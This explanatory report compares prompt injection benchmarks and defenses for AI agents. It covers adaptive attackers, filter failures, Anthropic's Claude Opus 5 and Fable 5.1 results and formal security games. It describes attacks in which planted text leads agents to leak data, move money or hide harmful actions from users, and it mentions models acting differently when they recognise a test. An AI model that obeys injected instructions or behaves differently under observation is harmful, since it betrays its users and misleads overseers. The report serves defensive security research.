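In the contest, a higher share of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded with Spotlighting (43.7%) than without it (28.8%). This difference may have little to do with Spotlighting, because participants did not know which challenges had a defense, and their skill and effort varied. MELON lowered the share of successful submissions against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%. That would discourage many attackers, but at least one participant still succeeded.

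### How far the results reach

Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had ample computing power, let the search see the filters' confidence scores, and described the defenses to some of the attacking models. They wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how much effort that would take. They justify this choice by pointing out that a defense that can be broken with a few days of computing is nothing like a cryptographic scheme, which would take more computing to break than anyone has.

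Many of the attacks took few queries. When the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed 13 queries with no defense, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. Spotlighting therefore barely increased the attacker's work. PIGuard increased it more, and might be useful in a system that blocks people after a few suspicious attempts.

The study mostly tested each defense alone, whereas a company might use several at once. Some runs added a second defense to Meta SecAlign. When that defense was PIGuard, the search still succeeded in 64% of cases. The study left out defenses that control the agent from outside the model, because they would have blocked the attacks by design in most of the chosen scenarios.

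The rates also can't be used to rank the defenses, because Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks, models and attacks for different defenses. They warn against comparing the results. For example, the 98% for RPO and the 71% for PIGuard are for different kinds of attack.

A defense that fails against a determined attacker can still stop a casual one. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this about filters, which are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks. A developer could reasonably use a filter for that purpose, but should not describe it as a solution to prompt injection.

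### AutoDojo's weaker attacker

*AutoDojo*, the 2026 benchmark by Ma and colleagues, assumes a more ordinary attacker, who can put text where an agent will read it and count how often the attack works, but cannot see the agent's reasoning or find out which defense it uses. An automated process has six rounds to improve each attack.

Ma and colleagues tested ten defenses on five models, using 389 cases from three of AgentDojo's workplaces and another set from AgentDyn. The AgentDojo results for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 include:

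| Defense | GPT-4o-mini, static | GPT-4o-mini, adaptive | Haiku 4.5, static | Haiku 4.5, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

DataFilter is a trained model that deletes injected instructions, and DRIFT plans the agent's steps in advance and checks its actions against the plan. On GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attacks succeeded at least twice as often as the static ones against all four of these defenses, but all four still had lower attack success rates than the undefended model. Across the ten defenses, those that restrict the agent's actions from outside the model generally held up best.

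PIGuard did much better in the study by Ma and colleagues than in the one by Nasr and colleagues. Adaptive attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro in the earlier study. The models and test cases differed, but differences between the attackers probably explain part of the gap. It is less clear which of the earlier attacker's advantages mattered. When Ma and colleagues let their attacker see PIGuard's scores and the reasons for each failure, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. Doubling the number of rounds raised it only to 30.8%.

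An adaptive test can also produce a lower attack success rate than a static one, as it did for undefended GPT-4o-mini. Ma and colleagues required every reported attack to be new, even when an old one worked better. Real attackers can use both old and new attacks, so the higher of the two rates is a better estimate of the risk.

Attack success also depended on how fully the user had specified the task. In some tasks, the user asked the agent to do whatever a document said, such as everything on a to-do list. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded in 54.2% of these cases, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified the action and all its details. The first figure is rough because it comes from only four user tasks, but the pattern is plausible, since an agent told to follow a document's instructions has little basis for rejecting an extra one.

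### Why a test needs an undefended baseline

The static attack succeeded in one of 389 cases against Haiku 4.5 with no defense, which is the 0.3% in the table. Adding a filter that does nothing and rerunning the test would also give an ASR of about 0.3%. That rate would measure the model's own resistance to the attack, so it couldn't be used as evidence that the filter works.

PIGuard lowered this rate to zero by stopping that one attack. It also reduced the number of ordinary tasks Haiku completed from 40 of 57 to 27. Reporting only the 0% would leave out this loss and make the result look like a success.

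The adaptive attacks do not settle whether PIGuard helps Haiku either. They succeeded in seven cases without a defense and in three with PIGuard, but Ma and colleagues ran each test once and say they do not treat small differences as findings. Measuring how much PIGuard helps would require a stronger attacker that succeeds more often against undefended Haiku.

Nasr and colleagues also ran their tests without defenses, and the results change the meaning of some of the headline figures:

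| Model | Added defense | ASR, static attack | ASR, automated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 35% | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | None | 5% | 96% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | Spotlighting | 1% | 99% |

Spotlighting's 1% attack success rate was measured on Meta SecAlign, where only 5% of the static attacks succeeded even without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting made almost no difference to either rate. PromptGuard's 26% and Model Armor's 28% are close to the 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defense, so those two filters barely reduced the success of even the static attacks.

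Meta built Meta SecAlign from Llama 3.3 70B, so that model is the right baseline. The training lowered the success rate of static attacks from 35% to 5%, but that of adaptive attacks only from 100% to 96%.

Comparison with an undefended baseline can also show a benefit that a static test misses. On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack success rate was zero with or without Spotlighting, but the search succeeded in 75% of cases without it and 47% with it. Spotlighting may have helped this model, but the search results varied considerably between runs, so confirming the benefit would require repeating the search.

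### Two broader comparisons from 2026

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight defenses on 13 datasets, mostly for question answering and summarization. The attacker tried to make the model insert phishing links or advertisements, or falsely report that a service was unavailable. With no defense, a standard static attack succeeded 72% of the time on average and an automated adaptive attack 99% of the time. The model had only four billion parameters, so these rates do not carry over to the leading commercial models.

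PISanitizer, which removes injected text, lowered the success rate of static attacks to 4%, but the adaptive attack still succeeded 86% of the time. For PIGuard, the rates were 22% and 79%. SecAlign++, a training defense, reduced the adaptive attack's success rate to 21%, but it also lowered the model's average score on ordinary tasks from 74% to 58%.

Adaptive attacks succeeded only 1% of the time against another defense, Attention Tracker, but the model's score on ordinary tasks fell to 15% because the defense rejected so much harmless material. Utility figures are therefore as necessary in adaptive tests as in static ones.

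Geng and colleagues also planted false information in documents without necessarily including any instructions. The model repeated the falsehood 81% of the time, both with no defense and with PIGuard, which looks for instructions and so has nothing to detect when a document contains only false information.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) compared the best static attack with the best adaptive attack for each of seven defenses and an undefended model. On one small model, the average attack success rate rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Across two models, the average increase was 15.8 percentage points.

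The real increase may be smaller, because the two tests used different cases. The static attacks ran on 420 cases, while the adaptive attacks ran on 40 that He and colleagues chose from those they considered vulnerable. They did this to save money, but a fair comparison would have run both kinds of attack on the same 40 cases.

He and colleagues also trained a model on attacks that another model had generated. The trained model became more resistant to attacks like those in the training data, but its ASR on an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7% because the generated attacks were too similar to one another. Their own defense, RETA, trains on more varied attacks and teaches the model to check each action against the user's request. Six adaptive attacks against RETA each succeeded in at most three of 40 cases (under 10%). Nobody outside the team has yet reported a retest.

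### What an attacker learns over 15 rounds

The tests of published defenses mostly used older or smaller models. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML, tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used the same three models as attackers. In each of 21 scenarios, the attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see the defender's earlier replies, while the defender started each round afresh.

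| Defending model | ASR, first round only | ASR within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

These rates come from a revised version of the paper. The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives 8.3% to 19.0% for 15 rounds.

Jain and colleagues used three scenarios to check whether attackers succeeded only because they had 15 attempts instead of one. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while attackers who also had 15 attempts but no record of the earlier ones succeeded in none of 36. In these scenarios, at least, success depended on learning from the defender, which a static benchmark does not test.

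Jain and colleagues then replayed successful attacks as a fixed list. The attacks worked again on the same model in 67.2% of trials, but on a different model in only 11.8%. A static benchmark built from attacks on one model may therefore make another model look secure only because nobody wrote the attacks for it.

Opus and Gemini also had opposite weaknesses that the overall rates didn't show. In a follow-up with 60 contests per model, attackers got Opus to reveal a secret 30 times and Gemini three times. In a scenario where the attacker faked a message from someone in authority, Gemini failed 26 times and Opus never did.

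The benchmark gave the defenders no tools, so it did not test whether an agent would send the email or move the money. Most combinations of scenario, attacker and defender had only five contests, and the attacking models sometimes refused to help. The success rate was still rising at round 15, so a longer contest would probably have produced higher rates.

### Adaptive tests that are too weak

An adaptive test can still be weak. *SecOPD* (2026) reports that, on the same benchmark, static attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign 28.9% of the time, a basic adaptive attack 5.5%, and a stronger automated one 94.0%. A developer who stopped at the basic adaptive attack would have thought the defense safer than the static test suggested. The stronger attack succeeded 97.9% of the time against the undefended model, so Meta SecAlign lowered its success rate by only 3.9 percentage points.

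In the same test, *SecOPD*'s new defense, which is also based on training, lowered the strongest attack's success rate to 9.0%, even though the attacker had trained specifically against it. This is somewhat encouraging, but as with RETA, the defense's developers ran the test.

Automated attacks sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the defense. *RAISED* (2026), which presents another defense, tried an adaptive attack that never received useful feedback and so could not improve. The paper does not count the attack's failure as a success for the defense, and it claims robustness only against static attacks. Many earlier papers on defenses would have been more accurate if they had limited their claims similarly.

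By late 2026, the older tests had become too easy for leading models. In a November 2026 Google DeepMind report, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues write that static attacks had stopped working on new frontier models by mid-2025. Attacks collected from a public contest among human attackers now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The only openly available adaptive attacker they could find also rarely succeeded, even on older models.

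They then built a stronger automated attacker and tested it on 100 new scenarios. It reliably got models to follow injected instructions, even models that had done well against the contest attacks. Open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 had very low resistance. More capable attacking models also did better against every target, so the success rate of adaptive attacks against a defense can rise over time even if the defense stays the same.

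These results do not directly measure how much harm an attacker could do to users. The attacker tried to make the model take harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, and a model may be less likely to refuse those than to refuse theft. Kurakin and colleagues also switched off the protections that Google runs outside the Gemini models.

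## The prompt injection results published for Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the abilities and risks of its model Claude Opus 5, gives the results of four prompt injection tests. Published on July 24, 2026, these results are the strongest recent case for low attack success rates.

| Test | Source of the attacks | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | ASR for Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
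| Fixed list | 1,130 attacks by human contestants | 28 | Up to 15 | 0.2% on one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| Coding | Automated attacker | 40 | 200 | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios |
| Computer use | Automated attacker | 14 | 200 | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario |
| Browser use | Professional testers | 129 | 10 | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios |

In the computer use test, the agent uses a mouse and keyboard to operate a graphical interface. All figures are for the model without Anthropic's extra safeguards against injection, and with "thinking" on, which lets it reason before it acts.

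### The fixed list

Until mid-2026, Anthropic reported results on an older list of attacks called Agent Red Teaming. It dropped the list because Claude models had scored at or near the best possible result for several releases. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated. It can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one, and a near-perfect score on it is weak evidence of how a model will handle newer attacks.

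Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, developed the replacement with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several AI developers. The replacement has 28 scenarios in which attackers try to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, deleting files or moving money. Gray Swan took attacks that people had submitted in a contest, removed duplicates, and kept 1,130 that worked against several models.

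Opus 5 had the lowest attack success rate of any model tested. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5. Gray Swan tested the other companies' models through their public interfaces, so those models may have had extra safeguards running.

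Rates for repeated attempts are more informative than rates for one attempt, because attackers can usually try again. They also can't be calculated from the single-attempt rate. If each attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 38% of the time. That is almost twice the measured rate, so some scenarios must be much easier to attack than others.

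### The contest behind the list

The list builds on an earlier public contest, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

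In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if it made the agent do something harmful and left no sign of this in the agent's final reply. Requiring concealment is sensible, since a user who notices the attack may be able to undo the harm, but it lowers the success rates. Attackers got the most resistant models to take the harmful action between 1% and 3% of the time, and fewer than half of those attacks also met the other criteria.

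Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to attacks of this kind, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. This information probably raised the rates. But each rate is an average that includes the failures of beginners and the early drafts of experts, so a skilled attacker could succeed more often. Successes against every model also kept accumulating at a roughly steady pace, which suggests that a longer contest would have produced more.

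They then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. About 67 of them (2.5%) worked against Opus 4.5. The list included 44 attacks that had originally beaten Opus 4.5, and at least half of those worked again. These made up under 2% of the list but at least about a third of the successes against Opus 4.5. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked against Opus 4.5.

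As in the replays by Jain and colleagues, a model's score therefore depends heavily on how many of the attacks were written for that model. The list used for Opus 5 contains no attacks written for it, because the contest took place before its release. In a later system card, for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic explains that models used in the contests typically do worse on the resulting list, and that it now reports scores only for models that were not used in them. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it also means that every score leaves out the attacks most likely to work against the model being tested.

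The number of attacks on a list can also overstate how varied they are. Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicates from the contest data by comparing digital fingerprints of the texts. A fingerprint changes if a single character changes, so this method catches exact copies but not rewordings. When they searched the successful attacks for near-copies, they found a group of 63, all from one participant. Together, these attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

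Like AgentDojo's 629 cases, these 63 attacks provide much less evidence than the same number of independent trials would. Anthropic does not say how Gray Swan removed duplicates from the 1,130 attacks.

### Share of attempts and share of scenarios

For the coding test, Gray Swan used Shade, an automated attacker that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. It made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, or 8,000 in total. About 45 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, an attempt-level rate of 0.56%. At least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios, a scenario-level rate of 32.5%.

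The 0.56% and 13 of 40 figures are both correct and come from the same run. A reader who saw only the first would probably conclude that the problem was nearly solved, while a reader who saw only the second would conclude that a patient attacker could get into about a third of the coding tasks.

The two rates together also show how the risk is distributed. If every attempt had the same probability *p* of success, the share of scenarios with at least one success in *n* attempts would be

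1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For *p* = 0.0056 and *n* = 200, this is 67%, or 27 of the 40 scenarios. Only 13 fell, so the successes must have been concentrated. The same calculation for other results in Anthropic's July card gives:

| Test and model | Attempt-level ASR | Scenarios expected if risk were equal | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56% | 27 of 40 | 13 |
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 40 of 40 | 23 |
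| Computer use, Opus 5 | 0.54% | 9 of 14 | 1 |
| Browser use, Opus 5 | 3.70% | About 40 of 129 | 11 |

The computer use test is the most extreme case. All 15 successful attempts were in one scenario, where 7.5% of the 200 attempts succeeded. None succeeded in the other 13 scenarios, which also had 200 attempts each. The overall rate of 0.54% is not close to the rate in any scenario.

Because the successful attacks are concentrated in the weak scenarios, a developer could remove most of them by fixing whatever those scenarios have in common. An agent that never does that kind of task may be safer than the average indicates. The concentration also means that an attacker's choice of target matters more than the number of attempts.

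There are also only 14 scenarios. One broken scenario is 7% of them, but if the 14 were a random sample of computer use tasks, the true share could be as high as about 30% at the usual 95% confidence level.

Safeguards can affect the two rates differently. Anthropic uses classifiers it calls probes to inspect the material an agent retrieves and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. In the coding test, probes reduced the attempt-level rate for Opus 5 to 0.18% and the number of broken scenarios to four. For Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model that only approved organizations can use, the attempt-level rate fell slightly, from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from eight to 11. The probes are unlikely to have made those extra scenarios easier to attack. With only 30 or 40 successes among 8,000 attempts, a few can occur in new scenarios by chance.

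Which rate matters more depends on the attack. The per-attempt rate is the natural measure when an attacker plants one text in many places without knowing which agents will read it, because the attacker can expect a share of them to obey. This holds only if the rate is for the attacker's best text. The scenario-level rate is closer to what a company needs if an attacker has targeted its agent and can keep trying.

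### The browser test and auto mode

The browser test used 129 simulated environments that Anthropic had kept out of the model's training. Anthropic chose environments in which the agent always encounters the attack, which makes the test harder than ordinary browsing, where the agent would never read many of the planted texts. A program in each environment checked whether the attack had worked.

Without safeguards, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 environments. On average, more than 40% of attempts in those environments succeeded, so a successful attack usually worked more than once.

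Anthropic then turned on auto mode, its strongest set of safeguards, which keeps the probes that inspect incoming text and adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. No attack succeeded in any of the 129 environments. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the share of such environments where these attacks would work is about 2.3%. The ten attempts in each environment are too similar to treat all 1,290 as independent, which would give a bound ten times lower.

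Auto mode contributed substantially to this result. Against Opus 4.8, about 400 of the 1,290 attempts succeeded without safeguards, and only one succeeded with auto mode. Many of the filters in the previous section had no comparable effect, even on static attacks.

The result still applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. In July, Anthropic called this an adaptive evaluation. In September, it described a slightly smaller version without calling it adaptive, and explained that the attacks had been generated against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and then applied to the newer ones. Neither card describes anyone revising the attacks to get past auto mode. The results also omit the share of legitimate actions that auto mode blocked, which a company would need to know before relying on it.

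### The ranking changes with the test

When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it reported that the model had the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark. In the July card, the model's attack success rate on the fixed list was 2.6%, the lowest after Opus 5's. In the browser test without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts against it succeeded, with at least one success in 71 of the 129 environments, which made it one of the two worst models in the comparison. A company choosing a model for a browser agent by its score on the fixed list could therefore have chosen one of the models most vulnerable to attack in the browser test.

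| Model | Fixed list, within 15 attempts | Coding, per attempt | Computer use, per attempt | Browser, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |

Sonnet 5, a smaller model, had the worst score on the fixed list and the best in coding and browsing. The columns use different units, so scores can be compared only within a column. But even the ranking of the models changes from one column to the next, so the four tests don't all measure a single quantity called "robustness to prompt injection".

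The same company made all four models, tested them with the same tools, and presumably trained them in similar ways. A low attack success rate on one test is therefore weak evidence about a different kind of task, even for the same model. Opus 5 did fairly well on all four tests, which is better evidence than any single result.

### Do real attackers have less access and fewer tries?

Anthropic warns that fixed datasets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and cites the study by Nasr and colleagues. It presents its automated tests as the remedy and argues that they are harder on the model than real attacks, because the attacker practices on the same scenarios used in the test and gets many attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts increase the chance that someone will notice.

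For a targeted attack on a well-monitored system, 200 attempts may well be too many to assume. An attacker who wants one particular company's files may have to guess which tools the company's agent has and what it is working on. A security team that sees 50 strange emails to the same agent can block the sender.

But in one important respect the coding test was easier on Opus 5 than a real attacker would be, because Gray Swan had trained the test's attacker against earlier models and did not retrain it on Opus 5. Anyone can pay to use Opus 5, so a real attacker could practice on it as often as the budget allows, without the target company noticing, and send the victim only the final version of the attack.

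Not knowing the deployment is also a limited obstacle for an attacker, because many people use the same few products with the same default settings, and the attacker can install those products too. In CAISI's retest of an older Claude model, attacks developed in one simulated workplace also worked in others.

The argument about an attacker having few tries assumes a single victim. In its September card, Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes, which could compromise every agent that summarizes it. At the 0.56% rate from the coding test, five or six of a thousand attempts would succeed, and no recipient would see more than one suspicious message. If the email worked as well as the texts in the weak computer use scenario, about 75 would succeed.

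A bug bounty, which pays people to attack the actual model, would help show whether skilled attackers succeed more often than the low rates suggest. Anthropic had run bounties for earlier models and published the results, but it was still setting up the one for Opus 5 when the July card appeared. It therefore published the card's lowest rates without a test in which skilled people attacked this model directly.

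A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports, using figures from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, that Opus 5 treated the situation as a test, and let this affect a real choice, in 32% of transcripts from an alignment audit. The share for Mythos 5.2 was 43%. Those audits look for misconduct by the model itself, not for prompt injection. cheema also objects that nobody has measured how much the awareness changes behavior, or in which direction. If models are more careful when a test is obvious, injections would succeed more often in ordinary use than the published rates suggest.

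### A stronger attacker on the same 40 scenarios

Less than six weeks after the Opus 5 card, Anthropic published results from a new version of Shade, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The new version attacked the same 40 coding scenarios, again with 200 attempts at each. The table gives each model's attempt-level attack success rate with thinking on, followed by the number of broken scenarios.

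| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

In July, 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, and 27 scenarios withstood all 200 attempts. In September, more than 90% of attempts succeeded, including at least one in every scenario. The July figure accurately measured one attacker's success rate, but it was too low by a factor of more than 160 as an estimate of what a better attacker could do.

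Another cause of the change is that Anthropic ran the September tests with classifiers that detect hacking and biology requests and can pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the run with the older attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests meant for Opus 5. Its attack success rate in July was 7.03%, so these handovers could account for the whole rise from 0.56% to 2.68%.

But they cannot account for the 90.93%. Anthropic confirms that the stronger attacker also beat Opus 5 itself, though it doesn't give the share of requests that Opus 4.8 answered in that run. If that share was again 57% and every attack on Opus 4.8 succeeded, about 79% of the attacks on Opus 5 must still have succeeded to produce the 90.93%.

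Sonnet 5 allows a cleaner comparison because it handed over no requests in the run with the older attacker. Its attack success rate rose from 0.3% in that run to 19.47% with the stronger attacker. In July, Anthropic had described Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 as within "a narrow band of low absolute rates" on the coding test. The stronger attacker revealed a wide gap between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 that the older one had been too weak to measure reliably.

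The probes lowered the attack success rate for Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, but did not reduce the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded. An attacker would need several attempts instead of one, so the probes, like PIGuard, would help most in a system that blocks repeated attempts.

Anthropic considers the new attacker a useful stress test, though one with more advantages than real attackers are likely to have. Gray Swan trained it on the same 40 scenarios used to test it, so some of its success may come from knowing those scenarios. Testing it on coding tasks it had never seen, as CAISI did with its own attacks, would show how much. Anthropic nevertheless plans to use this attacker for its main coding benchmark from now on.

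The September card also corrects a mistake in earlier cards. When Gray Swan tested Claude 5 models "without thinking", a changed default setting had left thinking on. With the setting fixed, the attack success rate for Opus 5 in computer use without thinking was 3.57%, in four scenarios, compared with 0.39%, in one scenario, on the July card. With thinking, it was 0.18%. The July card made thinking seem to hardly matter in this test because both rows measured nearly the same thing.

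### When one safeguard weakens another

Fable 5.1, the subject of the September card, shows how much test results for the same system can differ between a fixed list and an adaptive attacker. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and that Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse so that Anthropic can offer it to everyone. These safeguards include the classifiers that hand requests to older models.

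Gray Swan had meanwhile enlarged its fixed list to 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. With this list, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time, a record low. The rate for Opus 5 was 4.8%, up from 2.0% in July, but the two Opus 5 figures are not directly comparable because the list and the test conditions had changed. One attack in 1,653 succeeded after a handover to an older model, and four in 5,471 succeeded when Fable 5.1 answered. Anthropic concluded that the handovers did not reduce robustness on this benchmark.

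In the coding test, every successful attack was on a request meant for Fable 5.1 that Opus 4.8 answered instead. With the older attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests, and 9.77% of the attacks on those requests succeeded. None succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. With the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests, and the results imply that nearly nine in ten attacks on it succeeded. None succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

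The safeguard against hackers sent suspicious requests to a model that was worse at resisting injection, which made the product easier to hijack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. The 2,826 failed attacks are encouraging for Fable 5.1, but they don't establish how it would have handled the requests sent to the other model. The classifier chose which attacks Fable 5.1 faced, and those may have been the weaker ones.

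## Attempts to define a security game for AI agents

The published attack success rates for Claude Opus 5 were low, but a stronger attacker succeeded more often. A claim that holds against stronger attackers would have to bound the success rate of every attacker within stated limits, which requires a precisely defined security game for AI agents. Three papers from 2026 propose definitions, but none yet supports such a bound for agents as the encryption game does for ciphers.

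### A game for any AI system

In March, Villa and colleagues published the most general definition. They describe any AI system, from an image classifier to an agent, as two procedures. LEARN turns data into a model over several rounds of training. INFER takes the model, a user's prompt, and a context such as an email or web page, and returns a result. For an agent, the result can be a program that calls tools.

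A rule φ specifies which results are acceptable. If the user asks for a summary of unread emails and the agent forwards them to a stranger because of an instruction in one email, then φ(prompt, context, result) = 0. If the agent returns a correct and useful summary, φ = 1.

One game measures how the system behaves without an attacker. A procedure picks a prompt and a context without seeing the model, and the system is *p*-complete if, for every efficient procedure of this kind,

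Pr[φ(prompt, context, result) = 1] ≥ *p*

The security game adds an attacker with a stated set of powers:

1. The challenger trains the model. Depending on the powers granted, the attacker may replace training data or see the model after each round.
2. The attacker may inspect the finished model or send it queries, if the powers allow, and then chooses a prompt and a context.
3. The system produces a result, and the attacker wins if φ = 0.

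A further rule cancels trivial wins. An attacker who fills the training data with claims that elephants can fly, and then asks whether they can, gets no credit for the wrong answer. The attacker's advantage is

advantage = Pr[attacker wins] − (1 − *p*)

and the system is secure if no efficient attacker with those powers has an advantage above ε.

Subtracting 1 − *p* can make a bad system look secure. The procedure in the first game can be any efficient procedure, including one that contains a working injection. If a web page hijacks an agent 90% of the time, *p* is at most 0.1, so 1 − *p* is at least 0.9 and no attacker can have an advantage above 0.1. A developer who reports a low advantage therefore also has to report *p*.

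More fundamentally, nobody can run the game. Villa and colleagues state that φ cannot be implemented because no algorithm can decide what is correct, useful and harmless in every application. Their definition is still useful for proofs, which can refer to φ without computing it.

### Splitting a system into modules

Their main proof concerns a system with two modules. Suppose φ combines two requirements, that a result be harmless and that it be helpful. A "creative" module proposes a helpful result, and a "boring" module accepts it or rejects it as harmful. Villa and colleagues show that

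Pr[attacker beats the system] ≤ Pr[attacker beats the creative module] + Pr[attacker beats the boring module]

If no attacker beats the creative module more than 3% of the time or the boring module more than 2% of the time, none beats the whole system more than 5% of the time. The probabilities add because each module is responsible for a different requirement, and failing either requirement breaks the system. The proof is a reduction in which someone attacking one module builds the other, runs a whole-system attacker against the pair, and reuses whatever that attacker finds.

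The published proof is only a sketch, and it seems to need an extra condition. When the boring module correctly rejects a harmful proposal, the system returns an empty result. If φ counts an empty reply as unhelpful, the attacker wins even though neither module made a mistake. The bound holds if φ accepts an empty reply in such cases. That assumption is reasonable for blocking theft, but it ignores attackers who only want to stop the agent from working.

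Villa and colleagues also prove that limiting an attacker's advantage as strictly as cryptography does can conflict with learning. In their example, an attacker uses a trained cat-and-dog classifier to guess which of two versions of one training example it was trained on. If no attacker's advantage exceeds ε and there are *n* training examples, the classifier's accuracy is at most 1/2 + *n*ε, assuming that training does not depend on the names of the two categories. With a million examples, ε = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ would make the classifier almost no better than a coin flip, while ε = 10⁻⁶ would put no limit on its accuracy. A privacy guarantee for a useful model may therefore have to be far weaker than is standard in cryptography.

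### AgentSecBench's paired comparison

*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, May 2026) replaces φ with something a program can check. It plants a unique string, such as another customer's secret or the name of a forbidden tool, in the material an agent reads. A violation occurs if the string appears in the agent's response.

A challenger flips a bit *b*. If *b* = 0, the agent reads a benign document, and if *b* = 1, it reads one that the attacker has altered. The user's request and the information the agent is allowed to use stay the same. The agent is secure if, for every efficient attacker,

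|Pr[violation | *b* = 1] − Pr[violation | *b* = 0]| ≤ ε

The benchmark runs both versions of every task and estimates the difference:

estimated advantage = (violations with altered documents − violations with benign documents) / number of pairs

This comparison isolates the effect of the injection, because an agent that would have produced the forbidden string anyway adds equally to both counts. The benign runs also show whether a defense works only by refusing ordinary requests.

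Alpay and Alpay tested two small Qwen3 models, with eight pairs of tasks per game for each model and defense. No violation occurred with a benign document, so the estimated advantages are simply attack success rates:

| Defense | Injected instruction | Another customer's secret | Forbidden tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 19% | 94% |
| Markers around untrusted text | 6% | 56% | 69% |
| Filter for suspicious lines | 0% | 13% | 0% |
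| Removal of other customers' data | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Removal of forbidden tool names | 0% | 19% | 0% |
| All of these combined | 0% | 0% | 0% |

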